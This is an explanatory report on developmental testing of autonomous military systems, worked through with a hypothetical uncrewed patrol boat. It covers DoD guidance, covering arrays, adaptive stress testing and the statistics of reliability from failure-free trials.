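# Testing autonomous systems before deployment: developmental test and evaluation in defence and its use for AI agents

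## Developmental testing and what autonomy changes

Developmental test and evaluation takes place while engineers are still building a system. Testers use it to find faults, measure performance, and inform both the design and the decision to put the system into use (the fielding decision). Armed forces have tested aircraft, ships and vehicles this way for decades. Most of those machines had a trained person in control, so testers could leave much to that person's judgement. An autonomous system perceives, decides and acts towards a goal without continuous human control, so testers must also test the system's judgement.

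Official US guidance on how to do that is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, and some of its newer documents carry that name.)

A hypothetical navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat that can pass other vessels without collision. The boat has radar, cameras and software that plans its course. An operator ashore can watch it and send commands, but the radio link is slow and sometimes drops out, and nobody steers the boat from minute to minute. The system under test is the exact version of the hull, sensors and software that the testers take to sea. The navy also declares an operating envelope, meaning the range of conditions and tasks in which it expects the boat to perform acceptably. The envelope specifies certain wave heights, a minimum visibility and a maximum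 amount of traffic.

### Who tests what, and for which decision

Several activities inform the decision to field a system, and their names overlap. Contractor testing, for example, is part of developmental testing. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), both contractors and the government conduct developmental tests, but only the government conducts operational tests.

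| Activity | Who does it | Its question about the patrol boat | What it adds to the fielding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation | Researchers and developers, often with military users | Could an uncrewed boat do this job at all? | Early data on whether the technology is mature enough to pursue |
| Contractor developmental testing | The company building the boat | Do the parts, and then the whole boat, meet the contract? | Detailed engineering data and early fault reports |
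| Government developmental testing | Government testers independent of the company | Where does the boat do well, where does it do badly, and why? | Measured limits, known faults, readiness for operational testing |
| Operational testing | A government test agency, with typical users | Can an ordinary unit complete patrols with it in realistic conditions? | A judgement on effectiveness and suitability |
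| Certification | An authority responsible for one property, such as interoperability | Does the boat meet that authority's standard? | Clearance in that one respect |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020) lists eighteen duties for developmental testers. Testers check compliance with specifications, but they also have to supply the data engineers need to trace a failure to its root cause, stress the system in its intended mission environment, identify its limitations, and provide the measurements modellers need to check their simulations. Most of this work is meant to help people who can still change the design.

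This is how developmental testing differs from operational testing in practice. If the patrol boat hits a drifting target in fog during a developmental trial, the engineers learn where a limit lies and can look for the cause. In an operational test, the same collision is evidence against fielding the boat. Federal law also limits the developer's role in operational tests. Under the same Department of Defense instruction, for programmes under central oversight, typical users must run the system in conditions that simulate combat stress, and the contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would support the system in combat. A company that helped to develop the system may not set the criteria for evaluating it.

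Certification is narrower than either, so a boat could hold every certificate it needs and still steer badly in traffic. The instruction describes a cybersecurity authority to operate as "a necessary but not sufficient mechanism" even for assessing cybersecurity.

Developmental test results remain useful after operational testing starts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI, directs operational testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. An authority that is usually outside the test organisation then decides whether to field the system.

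### What the operator used to supply

On a crewed patrol boat, testers measure how far away the radar detects a hull, how fast the rudder responds and how long the boat takes to stop. They do not normally test whether the person at the wheel can tell a fishing boat that is about to turn from one that is hauling nets. The navy relies on training and years at sea for that skill. On the uncrewed boat, software makes that distinction, and no other process checks it if the test programme does not.

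The Department of Defense describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety mitigation. Without an operator, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators also catch bad data. If a jammer corrupts a crewed boat's satellite position, the skipper can look out of the window and see that the lighthouse is on the wrong side. An uncrewed boat has that check only if somebody designed it in. Participants surveyed at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems rated safety as the most critical challenge they faced. Part of the reason is that dangerous behaviour is hard to rule out. One good trial can show that the boat is able to stop within a given distance, but to show that it has no dangerous behaviour, testers would have to cover the whole operating envelope, which has far too many combinations of conditions to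 try them all.

The human layer that autonomy removes is itself fallible. Even with highly trained operators, the US military loses people and millions of dollars of equipment to accidents every year. The guidebook also gives the example of missile defence, where operators may have too little time to exercise any judgement about an incoming munition. They may fail to intercept it, trust the system blindly, or refuse to trust it at all. Keeping a person nominally in charge does not by itself restore the judgement lost to autonomy.

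Many systems still involve a person, though, and that person's role can change during a mission. A human in the loop must approve each decision, a human on the loop watches and steps in when necessary, and with the human out of the loop the system acts alone. The patrol boat might cross open water alone, then signal an operator for help in a crowded harbour mouth. Its testers then have to test the boat with the operator, without the operator, and during the handover between the two. They also have to test what happens if the boat signals for help and no one answers.

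### How an error travels from the sensors to the rudder

Military thinkers developed the observe, orient, decide, act loop as a model of how people make decisions. The Department of Defense uses it in the guidebook to divide an autonomous system's behaviour into stages that testers can examine. For the patrol boat, the stages are as follows.

In the *observe* stage, sensors turn physical signals into digital information. The information they capture depends on their noise, resolution and calibration, and on the environment. For example, choppy water scatters radar energy back at the boat, and this clutter can hide a small wooden hull. If the sensors miss the hull completely, the later stages have no data about it, and the boat may stay on course even though every other component is working correctly.

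*Orient.* Software interprets the observations using the mission settings and a world model, which is its stored representation of what kinds of things exist and how they behave. On the patrol boat, it merges radar and camera contacts and labels them. The world model limits what the system can infer from its data. For example, if the boat's model includes single vessels but not vessels under tow, the software will interpret a tug and its barge as two separate boats with open water between them. The next stage then receives a picture that omits the steel tow cable, even though the sensors worked perfectly.

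*Decide.* Planning software chooses among the available courses of action and settles conflicts between goals, such as avoiding traffic, staying in the patrol area and saving fuel. If the picture it receives shows a gap between the tug and the barge, steering between them may well be the best-scoring choice. Testers at this stage examine how the planner resolves conflicts, manages its time and energy budgets, and behaves in abnormal conditions.

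*Act.* The system turns commands into physical movement. Problems often come from a false assumption in the software about the hardware. For example, if the planner uses a turning rate taken from a lightly loaded boat, a boat with full tanks will swing wide of every planned turn.

A timing error can carry through all four stages even though each component would pass a bench test. Suppose the patrol boat and another vessel are closing at 20 metres per second, and image processing takes four seconds longer than the tracking software assumes. The camera's detection is correct but four seconds old, so the tracker puts the other vessel 80 metres farther away than it is. The planner's rule is to start turning at 400 metres, so it starts the turn at a true distance of 320 metres. The rudder responds at once, but the boat has only 16 seconds to get clear instead of the 20 its designers counted on.

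This is why the guidebook warns that an integrated system can fail even when every component works, and that testers can overestimate a system if they feed its components ideal inputs. Component tests are still useful because they produce measures of performance, such as the share of vessels that the camera software labels correctly. But the fielding decision also requires measures of effectiveness, such as how often the boat completes a patrol and passes everyone safely, and those come only from testing the assembled system in a mission setting. A patrol boat that ran entirely on hand-written rules, without any machine learning, would still be autonomous and could make the same late turn.

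Decisions also affect what the system observes next. A sharp turn heels the boat over and tilts the radar, which may then lose the contact that prompted the turn. Testers who record only the boat's track will see a late or erratic manoeuvre but cannot tell which stage caused it. They need the intermediate estimates too, and engineers have to build in a way to record them. Observing and acting involve the physical world, but orienting and deciding are entirely digital, so testers can feed those two stages simulated inputs and run them through a great many situations before anyone launches a boat.

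### The robot arm and the trouble with requirements

Testers usually start from requirements, which state what the system must do and therefore what counts as a pass. This still works about as well as ever for an autonomous system's power supply or radio, but often works less well for its behaviour.

The Department of Defense illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm that must avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. Systems engineers writing this requirement tend to go wrong in one of two ways. In the first, they try to specify everything, writing "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". Since a tool is an object, no arm can satisfy both. They might then limit the ban to objects on a reference list, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace, so an arm could hit something unlisted, such as a technician's hand, without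 violating any requirement. In the second, reviewers delete each statement about behaviour as untestable or not specific enough, until the only one left is too general for a designer to know what to build or a tester to know what to measure.

The patrol boat, for example, might be required to keep 200 metres from every vessel and also to patrol a harbour entrance whose channel is 150 metres wide. Whenever a ferry comes in, the boat must break one of these requirements. A human skipper with the same orders would slow down, keep to the edge and let the ferry pass, without written instructions to do so. Plans for using military equipment contain many such unstated assumptions, because their writers could rely on people to fill them in. For an autonomous system, somebody has to make these assumptions explicit for both the designer and the tester.

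The department advises writing requirements that define which decisions the system must make, what knowledge each one calls for, how to judge whether a decision was good, and the range of operating conditions covered. For the boat, one such decision is when to alter course for a crossing vessel. The boat needs to know that vessel's position, speed and probable type, and testers could score the decision on closest approach and on progress along the patrol route. Such requirements are clearly better than a flat ban on proximity, but they are still incomplete. Engineers write them without knowing the details of the situations the boat will meet, and behaviour that is right in one situation can be wrong in the next. Some of what the boat ought to do will become clear only in trials, so engineers have to use test results to revise the requirements as well as to check whether the boat meets them.

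### From separate stages to a continuum

The older arrangement allowed little feedback of that sort. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes how the service traditionally tested aircraft. Developmental testing came first and dealt mainly with safety of flight and technical specifications. Operational testing followed as a distinct phase and dealt with tactics and use. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to its designers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. An aircraft that passed both was cleared for service, and testing was essentially complete once it could perform all its intended missions.

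The committee says this process has worked well for most Air Force weapons over some 70 years but concludes that it fails for AI. It argues that a deployed model is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data, and that its developers will then collect new data and retrain it. Each retraining produces a somewhat different system from the one that was tested. Because the process ends at fielding, it does not cover these new versions.

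The Department of Defense proposes instead to treat testing as a continuum. Testing would span the whole life of the system, from early prototypes to years after fielding. It would happen as often as the system changes, which for software can mean weekly or even daily. It would also supply information for whatever decision comes next, whereas the older programme reported mainly at a few large milestones. On the patrol boat, new navigation software might arrive every week and a modified hull every other year. The test team would run automated checks on each software release and sea trials on each modified hull, and would have to track which combination of software and hull produced each result.

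The Department of Defense points to a conflict between speed and quality in this approach, because independent testers must report fast enough to be useful without undermining the credibility of their conclusions. In the 2020 instruction, the department encouraged developmental and operational testers to plan together and pool data, but warned that tests run alongside training or exercises, though efficient, are more likely to miss a significant problem. It also stated that integrated testing does not replace the initial operational test that the law requires before full-rate production, so at least one separate stage remains even under a continuum.

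By policy, developmental testing starts while requirements are still being set, but the department concedes in the guidebook that testers have often played a minimal part in this early work. GAO compared the department's binding policies with the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. The policies for software and for urgent needs contained some of these practices, but the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed fully with seven. In November 2025, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense ordered both a more adaptable approach to testing and less test oversight. It came too late for GAO to assess their combined effect.

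### The 2025 guidebook and the documents around it

The guidebook grew out of workshops on the subject. According to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page, the office responsible for developmental testing held the first in 2015 and others in 2019 and 2022. The office planned to publish the guidebook in 2024, but the finished text is dated September 2025.

It covers military systems, such as the patrol boat, that act physically and independently on land, in water, in the air or in space, whether their decisions come from machine learning or complex hand-written rules. It leaves out simple automatic devices, automation that assists a human operator, commercial systems with no military purpose, and business systems and decision aids that take no physical action, such as a program that advises a human captain on course changes.

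Beyond the two overarching challenges, the decision loop and the move to a continuum, the Department of Defense names 13 specific ones:

- requirements
- test infrastructure
- personnel
- exploitable vulnerabilities
- safety
- ethics
- data
- human-autonomy teaming
- black box components
- mission evolution
- dynamic learning
- test adequacy and coverage
- integration and interoperability

A large matrix matches each challenge to methods that may help with it. The department does not claim that these methods are sufficient to guarantee success or that they include every useful one. The guidebook is advice, so a programme can depart from it without breaking any rule.

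The binding rules are in other documents, some of which have changed. Instruction 5000.89 is still the general policy for developmental testing, but the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) superseded its content on operational testing and on live-fire testing, which examines how well systems survive attack and how lethal they are. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list, with entries up to late August 2026, includes both instructions. The department's *DoW Manual 5000.103 Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) cites 5000.89 as part of its authority, which also suggests that the developmental half remains in force. The December 2024 version of Manual 5000.101 was still current in mid-2026. The National Academies study is outside advice, not policy. For AI components, the guidebook refers readers to a companion volume on AI-enabled systems, which the Defense Acquisition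 University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates to February 2025.

Neither the guidebook nor the manual was written for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model combined with tools, memory and a control loop so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. The guidebook covers only systems that take physical action, which rules out an agent that edits files or places orders. The Department of Defense excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning from the manual, and says it will update the text when test procedures for them mature.

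## Covering a space of conditions too large to test

The navy has declared an operating envelope for its patrol boat, and the testers must choose which conditions inside it to try. Coverage is how much of the envelope a set of tests represents. The Department of Defense treats coverage as the number and spread of test points, and considers the realism of each point separately. A trial against a real trawler in a real fog bank is very realistic but covers a single point. If the testers repeat it 50 times, they learn how much the boat's behaviour varies in that fog bank, but not how it behaves in rain.

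Code coverage is a different measure, the share of a program's source code that runs during a test. It is a useful check on hand-written software because a line that never ran could contain any mistake. It is of very little use for a neural network, which does much the same calculations on every image. One photograph of empty sea can run nearly all of the boat's image-recognition code.

Suppose the navy lists ten factors that might affect the boat: wave height, visibility, daylight, rain, current, the number of other vessels, the type, speed and approach angle of the nearest one, and the quality of the satellite position signal. With four levels for each factor, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at an hour each would take about 120 years. Real lists are longer and include terrain, adversaries and friendly forces, and the Department of Defense estimates that the possible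 conditions could easily number in the "billions to trillions of combinations". At four levels each, fifteen factors are enough for just over a billion combinations, and twenty for just over a trillion.

### Designs that estimate and designs that spread

In a designed experiment, testers change several factors at once, following a plan that lets them separate the effects afterwards. Suppose they record the patrol boat's average closest approach to another vessel in four conditions. It is 210 metres in clear, calm weather, 200 metres when the sea is choppy, 190 metres in fog, and 120 metres in fog on a choppy sea. They can then fit a simple model:

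closest approach = 210 − 20 × fog − 10 × chop − 60 × (fog × chop)

Here fog and chop are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Testers who had changed only one factor at a time would have predicted 180 metres for fog and chop together, which is 60 metres too optimistic.

Repeated runs also let the testers put a margin of error on each number. That makes designed experiments the best choice for questions such as how much fog reduces performance. But a model with few terms assumes that performance changes smoothly between the tested levels, so it can miss a sudden failure at an untested wave height. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning components may have no underlying physics model that predicts their outputs consistently, so smoothness is a weaker assumption for them than for a hull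 or an engine.

Space-filling designs suit factors that vary continuously, especially in simulation. For 100 runs, a common type called the Latin hypercube divides each factor's range into 100 slices and uses every slice once. Engineers often use the results to fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slow simulator. The runs spread well along each factor, but they cover few combinations of factors. With ten factors, cutting each range in half produces 1,024 blocks, so 100 runs leave at least 924 blocks untested. If the boat fails only when three factors each fall within a particular tenth of their range, the failure region is a thousandth of the space, and 100 runs will probably miss it.

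### Covering every small combination

In a covering array of strength *t*, every combination of settings for any *t* factors appears in at least one run. Strength two covers every pair of settings from different factors, and strength three covers every triple.

The patrol boat's ten factors have four levels each. They form 45 pairs with 16 combinations of levels per pair, or 720 two-way combinations, and 120 groups of three with 64 combinations per group, or 7,680 three-way combinations. Each run sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 two-way and 120 three-way combinations. Covering every two-way combination therefore takes at least 720/45 = 16 runs, and covering every three-way combination takes at least 7,680/120 = 64 runs.

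Those minimums are reachable only if no combination ever repeats. As Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, explains, a classical construction achieves this for pairs with up to five four-level factors. With ten factors some repetition is unavoidable. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, listed the proven minimums and the smallest arrays then known:

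| Combinations to cover | Number of them | Minimum by simple division | Proven minimum | Smallest array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 720 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| All triples | 7,680 | 64 | 76 | 112 |
| All groups of four | 53,760 | 256 | 304 | 508 |
| All groups of six | 860,160 | 4,096 | 4,864 | 11,197 |

The figure of 76 is four times 19. The runs at each of the four wave heights must together cover every pair of settings among the other nine factors, which takes at least 19 runs. Mathematicians know the true minimum only in special cases, so the gaps between the last two columns may still narrow.

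The navy could plausibly sail 24 trials, or even 112, and leave 11,197 to a simulator. Someone also has to remove the impossible combinations. For example, if the traffic factor is set to "no other vessels", the speed of the nearest vessel has no meaning.

A covering array does not guarantee coverage of combinations larger than those it was built to cover. Each run contains 120 triples, so a 24-run pairwise suite covers at most 2,880 of the 7,680 possible triples and misses at least 4,800. Because the same suite covers 100% of pairs, at most 37.5% of triples and about 0.002% of full combinations, a coverage percentage means little unless the testers state which combinations it counts.

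A smaller suite shows how a fault gets through. Take three factors with two levels each:

| Run | Visibility | Sea | Other vessel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Calm | Steel | Camera and radar both detect it |
| 2 | Clear | Choppy | Wooden | Radar misses it, camera detects it |
| 3 | Fog | Calm | Wooden | Camera misses it, radar detects it |
| 4 | Fog | Choppy | Steel | Camera misses it, radar detects it |

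These four runs include all 12 pairs of settings, and the boat passes safely every time. But no run combines fog, a choppy sea and a wooden vessel ahead. In those conditions, neither sensor detects anything and the boat holds its course. A three-way suite would include this case, but it would need to run all eight combinations.

Testers also could not use the four runs to separate the effect of the hull material from the interaction between fog and chop, because the wooden vessel appears only when exactly one of fog and chop is present.

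### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Pairwise testing is worthwhile only if one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, checked this for conventional software by counting how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data-management system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls described in enough detail, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. For an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.

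Later work found the same upper limit. All or nearly all software failures in thousands of reports involved at most six interacting variables, according to *Our Research Program*, a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the share of failures that testing only pairs of variables would catch at 50% to 97%, depending on the study.

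A plausible reason for the pattern is that programmers seldom write branches that depend on as many as eight conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute, which in the program is a branch with two conditions.

The record is weaker evidence than it appears, though. A failure enters a database only after somebody has encountered it, reported it and worked out its cause. A fault that needs eight conditions to trigger it rarely causes a failure, so such faults would rarely appear in the data even if many systems had them. The medical-device study also excluded 233 of its 342 recalls because their records lacked detail.

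The case closest to the patrol boat is NASA's Remote Agent, hand-written software that made plans for a spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs in two categories, failures to find a plan and incorrect plans, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well for real-time software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as the patrol boat's does. A covering array can specify fog and a fast approaching vessel, but it does not specify the timing of events, such as the radar losing contact two seconds into a turn.

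Learned perception raises a further problem because a neural network's output depends on every pixel, not on a code branch for "fog and chop". Testers must also choose which factors to vary and, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out, divide continuous quantities into a finite number of levels. If they treat visibility of 500 to 1,000 metres as one level, they assume that the network behaves the same way throughout that range.

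In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) came close to testing the few-factor assumption directly. They took trained models for five tasks, including traffic-sign recognition and object detection for cars, and distorted the inputs with effects such as blur, darkening and altered contrast. Three distortions at six severity levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. They measured accuracy on the 91 combinations with at most two distortions, then trained a statistical model on those results to predict accuracy on the other 125. To check the predictions, they also measured accuracy on those 125.

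The predictions were good, with an aggregate error below 7% across tests with three and four distortions. In the hardest region, where all three distortions were at level three or above, the largest error on any task was about 11 percentage points of accuracy (0.109).

This supports the few-factor assumption, but only for average accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues asked whether a test would reveal a particular fault, which average accuracy can hide. If the boat's classifier misses a type of vessel that appears in one image per thousand, average accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the prediction error. Arif and colleagues also tested fixed images and texts, so their results don't cover control, where each action changes the next input. For learned control, the few-factor assumption is still a guess. A pairwise suite is still worth running on the patrol boat because it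 needs few tests, but a clean result is weak evidence that no dangerous combination exists.

### Searching for failures

Testers can also use software to search for failures. The Department of Defense lists several such methods among its remedies for poor coverage, including boundary testing and automatic domain randomisation.

Boundary testing is a search for the conditions at which a system starts to fail. If the boat passes safely at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and collides at 20, testers can try 15, then 12.5 or 17.5 depending on the result. Five such tests locate the limit to within about 0.3 metres per second, provided the range contains only one limit. With several factors the limit becomes a surface, and software has to use the results so far to choose each new test.

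Domain randomisation draws simulated conditions, such as wave height, lighting and sensor noise, at random. Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges as the system learns to cope with them. Developers use these methods mainly for training, but testers can also use them to find how far conditions can vary before performance drops. Random draws are a weak way to search for failures because most of the encounters they produce are easy.

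Adaptive stress testing directs the search. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) formulates the problem as follows:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Each *s* is a state of the simulated world, each *a* is a disturbance from the environment, and *E* is the set of failures. The goal is the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. For the patrol boat, the search would run like this:

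1. Testers define a failure, such as contact between two hulls, and put the simulator in a starting state.
2. The search algorithm picks a disturbance, for example an error in the radar range or a change in the other vessel's course. The boat's own software responds as it normally would.
3. The simulator advances one step. It returns the probability of what happened and whether a failure has occurred.
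4. The algorithm scores the step. Probable disturbances score better than improbable ones, and a run that ends without a failure takes a large penalty.
5. The algorithm adjusts its choices towards those that scored well and starts again. After many runs, testers keep the most probable failure it has found.

Suppose one route to a collision needs one rare radar error with a probability of one in a million. Another needs three ordinary, independent errors in a row, each with a probability of one in 20. The probability of all three is one in 8,000, so the second route scores much higher and engineers should look at it first.

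The algorithm needs no access to the system's internals, which makes it practical for software the government did not write. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. The search looked for the most likely ways a near mid-air collision could happen, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The paper also introduced a variant that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another, so testers can check whether a software update has made anything worse.

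In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), adaptive stress testing found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline searches did. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), adaptive stress testing found more probable failures with deep reinforcement learning than with a tree search, and found them more efficiently.

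A search can also return useless failures. If any collision counts as a failure, the algorithm may steer another vessel into a stationary patrol boat, which no navigation software could prevent. The next steps proposed in the work on autonomous vehicles were a narrower definition of failure and more realistic pedestrians.

### Why the number of failures found is not a failure rate

Suppose the patrol boat collides in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters. A simulator that draws encounters as they occur at sea would produce about one collision per 100,000 runs. A directed search, which selects encounters likely to cause collisions, might produce 400 in 10,000 runs. That 4% depends on how the search selected encounters, so it doesn't estimate the boat's collision rate at sea. A much safer boat might also collide in 4% of runs if the search found the one kind of encounter it handles badly.

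Testers can recover the true rate if they know how much more likely the search made each failure. If each of the 400 collisions was 4,000 times as likely in the search as at sea, each counts as 1/4,000 of a collision. Together they amount to 0.1 collisions in 10,000 runs, or one in 100,000 again. This method, called importance sampling, requires that the search's probabilities are known and that it leaves out no dangerous region. Adaptive stress testing usually meets neither condition, because its algorithm changes as it learns and concentrates on the most likely route to failure.

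The probability of failure is the total across all routes to failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely route. If there are 10,000 separate routes to a collision, each with a probability of one in ten million, the boat collides on average once in every 1,000 encounters, even though each route looks negligible. All of these figures depend on how well the simulator matches real conditions at sea.

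*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) warns that a strategy which reveals many individual failures can create misplaced confidence while offering little insight into the system. It proposes learning readable rules from passed and failed tests. For the patrol boat, such a rule might be that collisions occur when waves exceed 1.5 metres and visibility is below 500 metres. The navy could use that rule to narrow the boat's operating envelope, which it could not do with 400 collision logs alone.

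### Conditions that nobody listed

Every method so far depends on a list of conditions to test. A covering array covers pairs of listed factors, and a search algorithm can apply only the disturbances that somebody programmed. Critics can fairly object that the accident will come from something missing from the list, such as the steel cable between a tug and its barge.

Randomising the order of the trials helps a little with factors the testers did not list. If they sail all the fog runs in the morning, an effect of the tide may look like an effect of fog. If the order is random, the tide adds scatter to the results without favouring either condition. But randomising does not add conditions missing from the test plan, such as a tow cable.

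Hazard analysis is a better source of missing factors. The Department of Defense lists system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) among its methods for improving coverage. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, draw the loops of commands and feedback that control the system, and ask how each command could become unsafe. For the patrol boat's command to turn away from another vessel, they would consider four possibilities:

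- The planner never issues the command, perhaps because the software took a tug and its barge for two separate boats.
- The planner issues it when turning is itself dangerous, for example towards a swimmer.
- The command comes too late, because the camera images are four seconds old.
- The turn stops too soon, because the boat heels over and the radar loses the contact.

Each answer suggests a test condition that a list of weather and traffic conditions would probably lack: a vessel under tow, a swimmer, a processing delay, a steep angle of heel. The method does not estimate how likely any of them is, and it depends on the diagram being complete. If the analysts forget that the operator ashore can also send steering commands, they will not ask what happens when the operator's commands conflict with the planner's.

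Unscripted trials can reveal situations that a diagram of factors leaves out. The navy could let the boat patrol a busy harbour with a safety crew aboard, while fishermen and ferries operate as usual, and record every situation that fits no listed factor. It could also use the records to make a rough estimate of what is still missing. Under a rule developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If four kinds of situation occurred only once in 100 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 4%. The estimate holds only for similar waters, and it does not cover an enemy who is trying to surprise the boat.

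Adding a newly found factor to the list may require few or no extra runs. Colbourn and colleagues found an array that covers all pairs of settings for twelve four-level factors in 24 runs, the same number as for ten. The navy could therefore add tow cables and processing delays to its pairwise suite without adding trials.

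## What failure-free trials prove, and how reliability growth is measured

Suppose the patrol boat meets 100 other vessels during its sea trials and passes every one safely. A boat that collides in one encounter out of 200, on average, would still have a 61% chance of doing this. Testers therefore work out the highest collision rate that would still give the boat a reasonable chance of completing the trial without a collision.

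### How many clean encounters are enough

Let *p* be the probability of a collision in any one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of *n* encounters in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean encounters the limit is about 3%, so the testers cannot rule out that the boat collides in one encounter out of 34. To show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 clean encounters, which would take about ten months at ten encounters a day.

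If there is one collision during the trial, the testers have to add the probability of exactly one collision, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side, and the required number of encounters rises to about 4,740. With two collisions it is about 6,290. The testers also have to fix the rule for passing before they start. If they plan for 2,995 encounters but would extend the trial to 4,740 after one collision, a boat that collides in exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters can pass with no collisions in 2,995 encounters or with one in 4,740. Its overall chance of passing is then 7.6% instead of 5%.

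The 95% means that a boat with a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this boat has a 95% chance of being safe, which also depends on how likely the boat was to be safe before the trial. A good boat can also fail. One that collides in 1 in 10,000 encounters is ten times better than the navy requires, but it would still have at least one collision in 26% of such trials.

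### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but encounters on the same day share the same weather, sensor calibration and often ferries. If the navy collects its 2,995 encounters over 60 days, and all encounters on a given day would have the same outcome, it effectively has only 60 trials. The upper limit is then 4.9% instead of 0.1%. Real data fall between these extremes.

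Conditions also have to occur in the trial about as often as they will in service. Suppose all the trials take place in daylight, but in service one encounter in ten will be at night, and the boat collides in one night encounter out of 50. Its collision probability in service is then at least 1 in 500, twice the limit the navy believes it has shown. Covering arrays and directed searches over-represent unusual conditions to improve coverage, so testers cannot put a count of their clean runs into this formula either.

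The system under test also has to stay the same. If the navy installs new software every week and logs 100 encounters a week, each version gets only 100 encounters, and the limit for the current version is about 3%. Testers can combine encounters across versions only if they can show that the changes do not affect the risk of collision.

Testers also have to notice each failure. They judge whether behaviour was correct using a standard or procedure called a test oracle. If the oracle fails to detect a light scrape along another vessel's hull, the encounter counts as a success.

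### Rates too low to test

For the patrol boat, 2,995 encounters would be expensive but possible. Critical systems on airliners must meet a far stricter requirement, commonly less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this a reasonable demand. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with one such system, would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

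Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

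Speeding up the tests helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 16 months. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

Engineers can try to get round the problem by having two separately written programs check each other, but the programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is because some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is hard for both programs. If each program fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters and the failures are independent, both fail together in only one in a million. Now suppose all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, where each program fails one time in ten, independently of the other. Each program still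 fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters overall, but both fail together in 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the first estimate.

They also derived a rule for an observer with no prior information. If a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run another *t* hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance is 91% for another 100 hours, 50% for another 1,000, and 10% for another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours.

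In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited this work and maintained that its basic argument was still valid. But they rejected the common reading that it sets one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt concerned the test equipment and the oracle.

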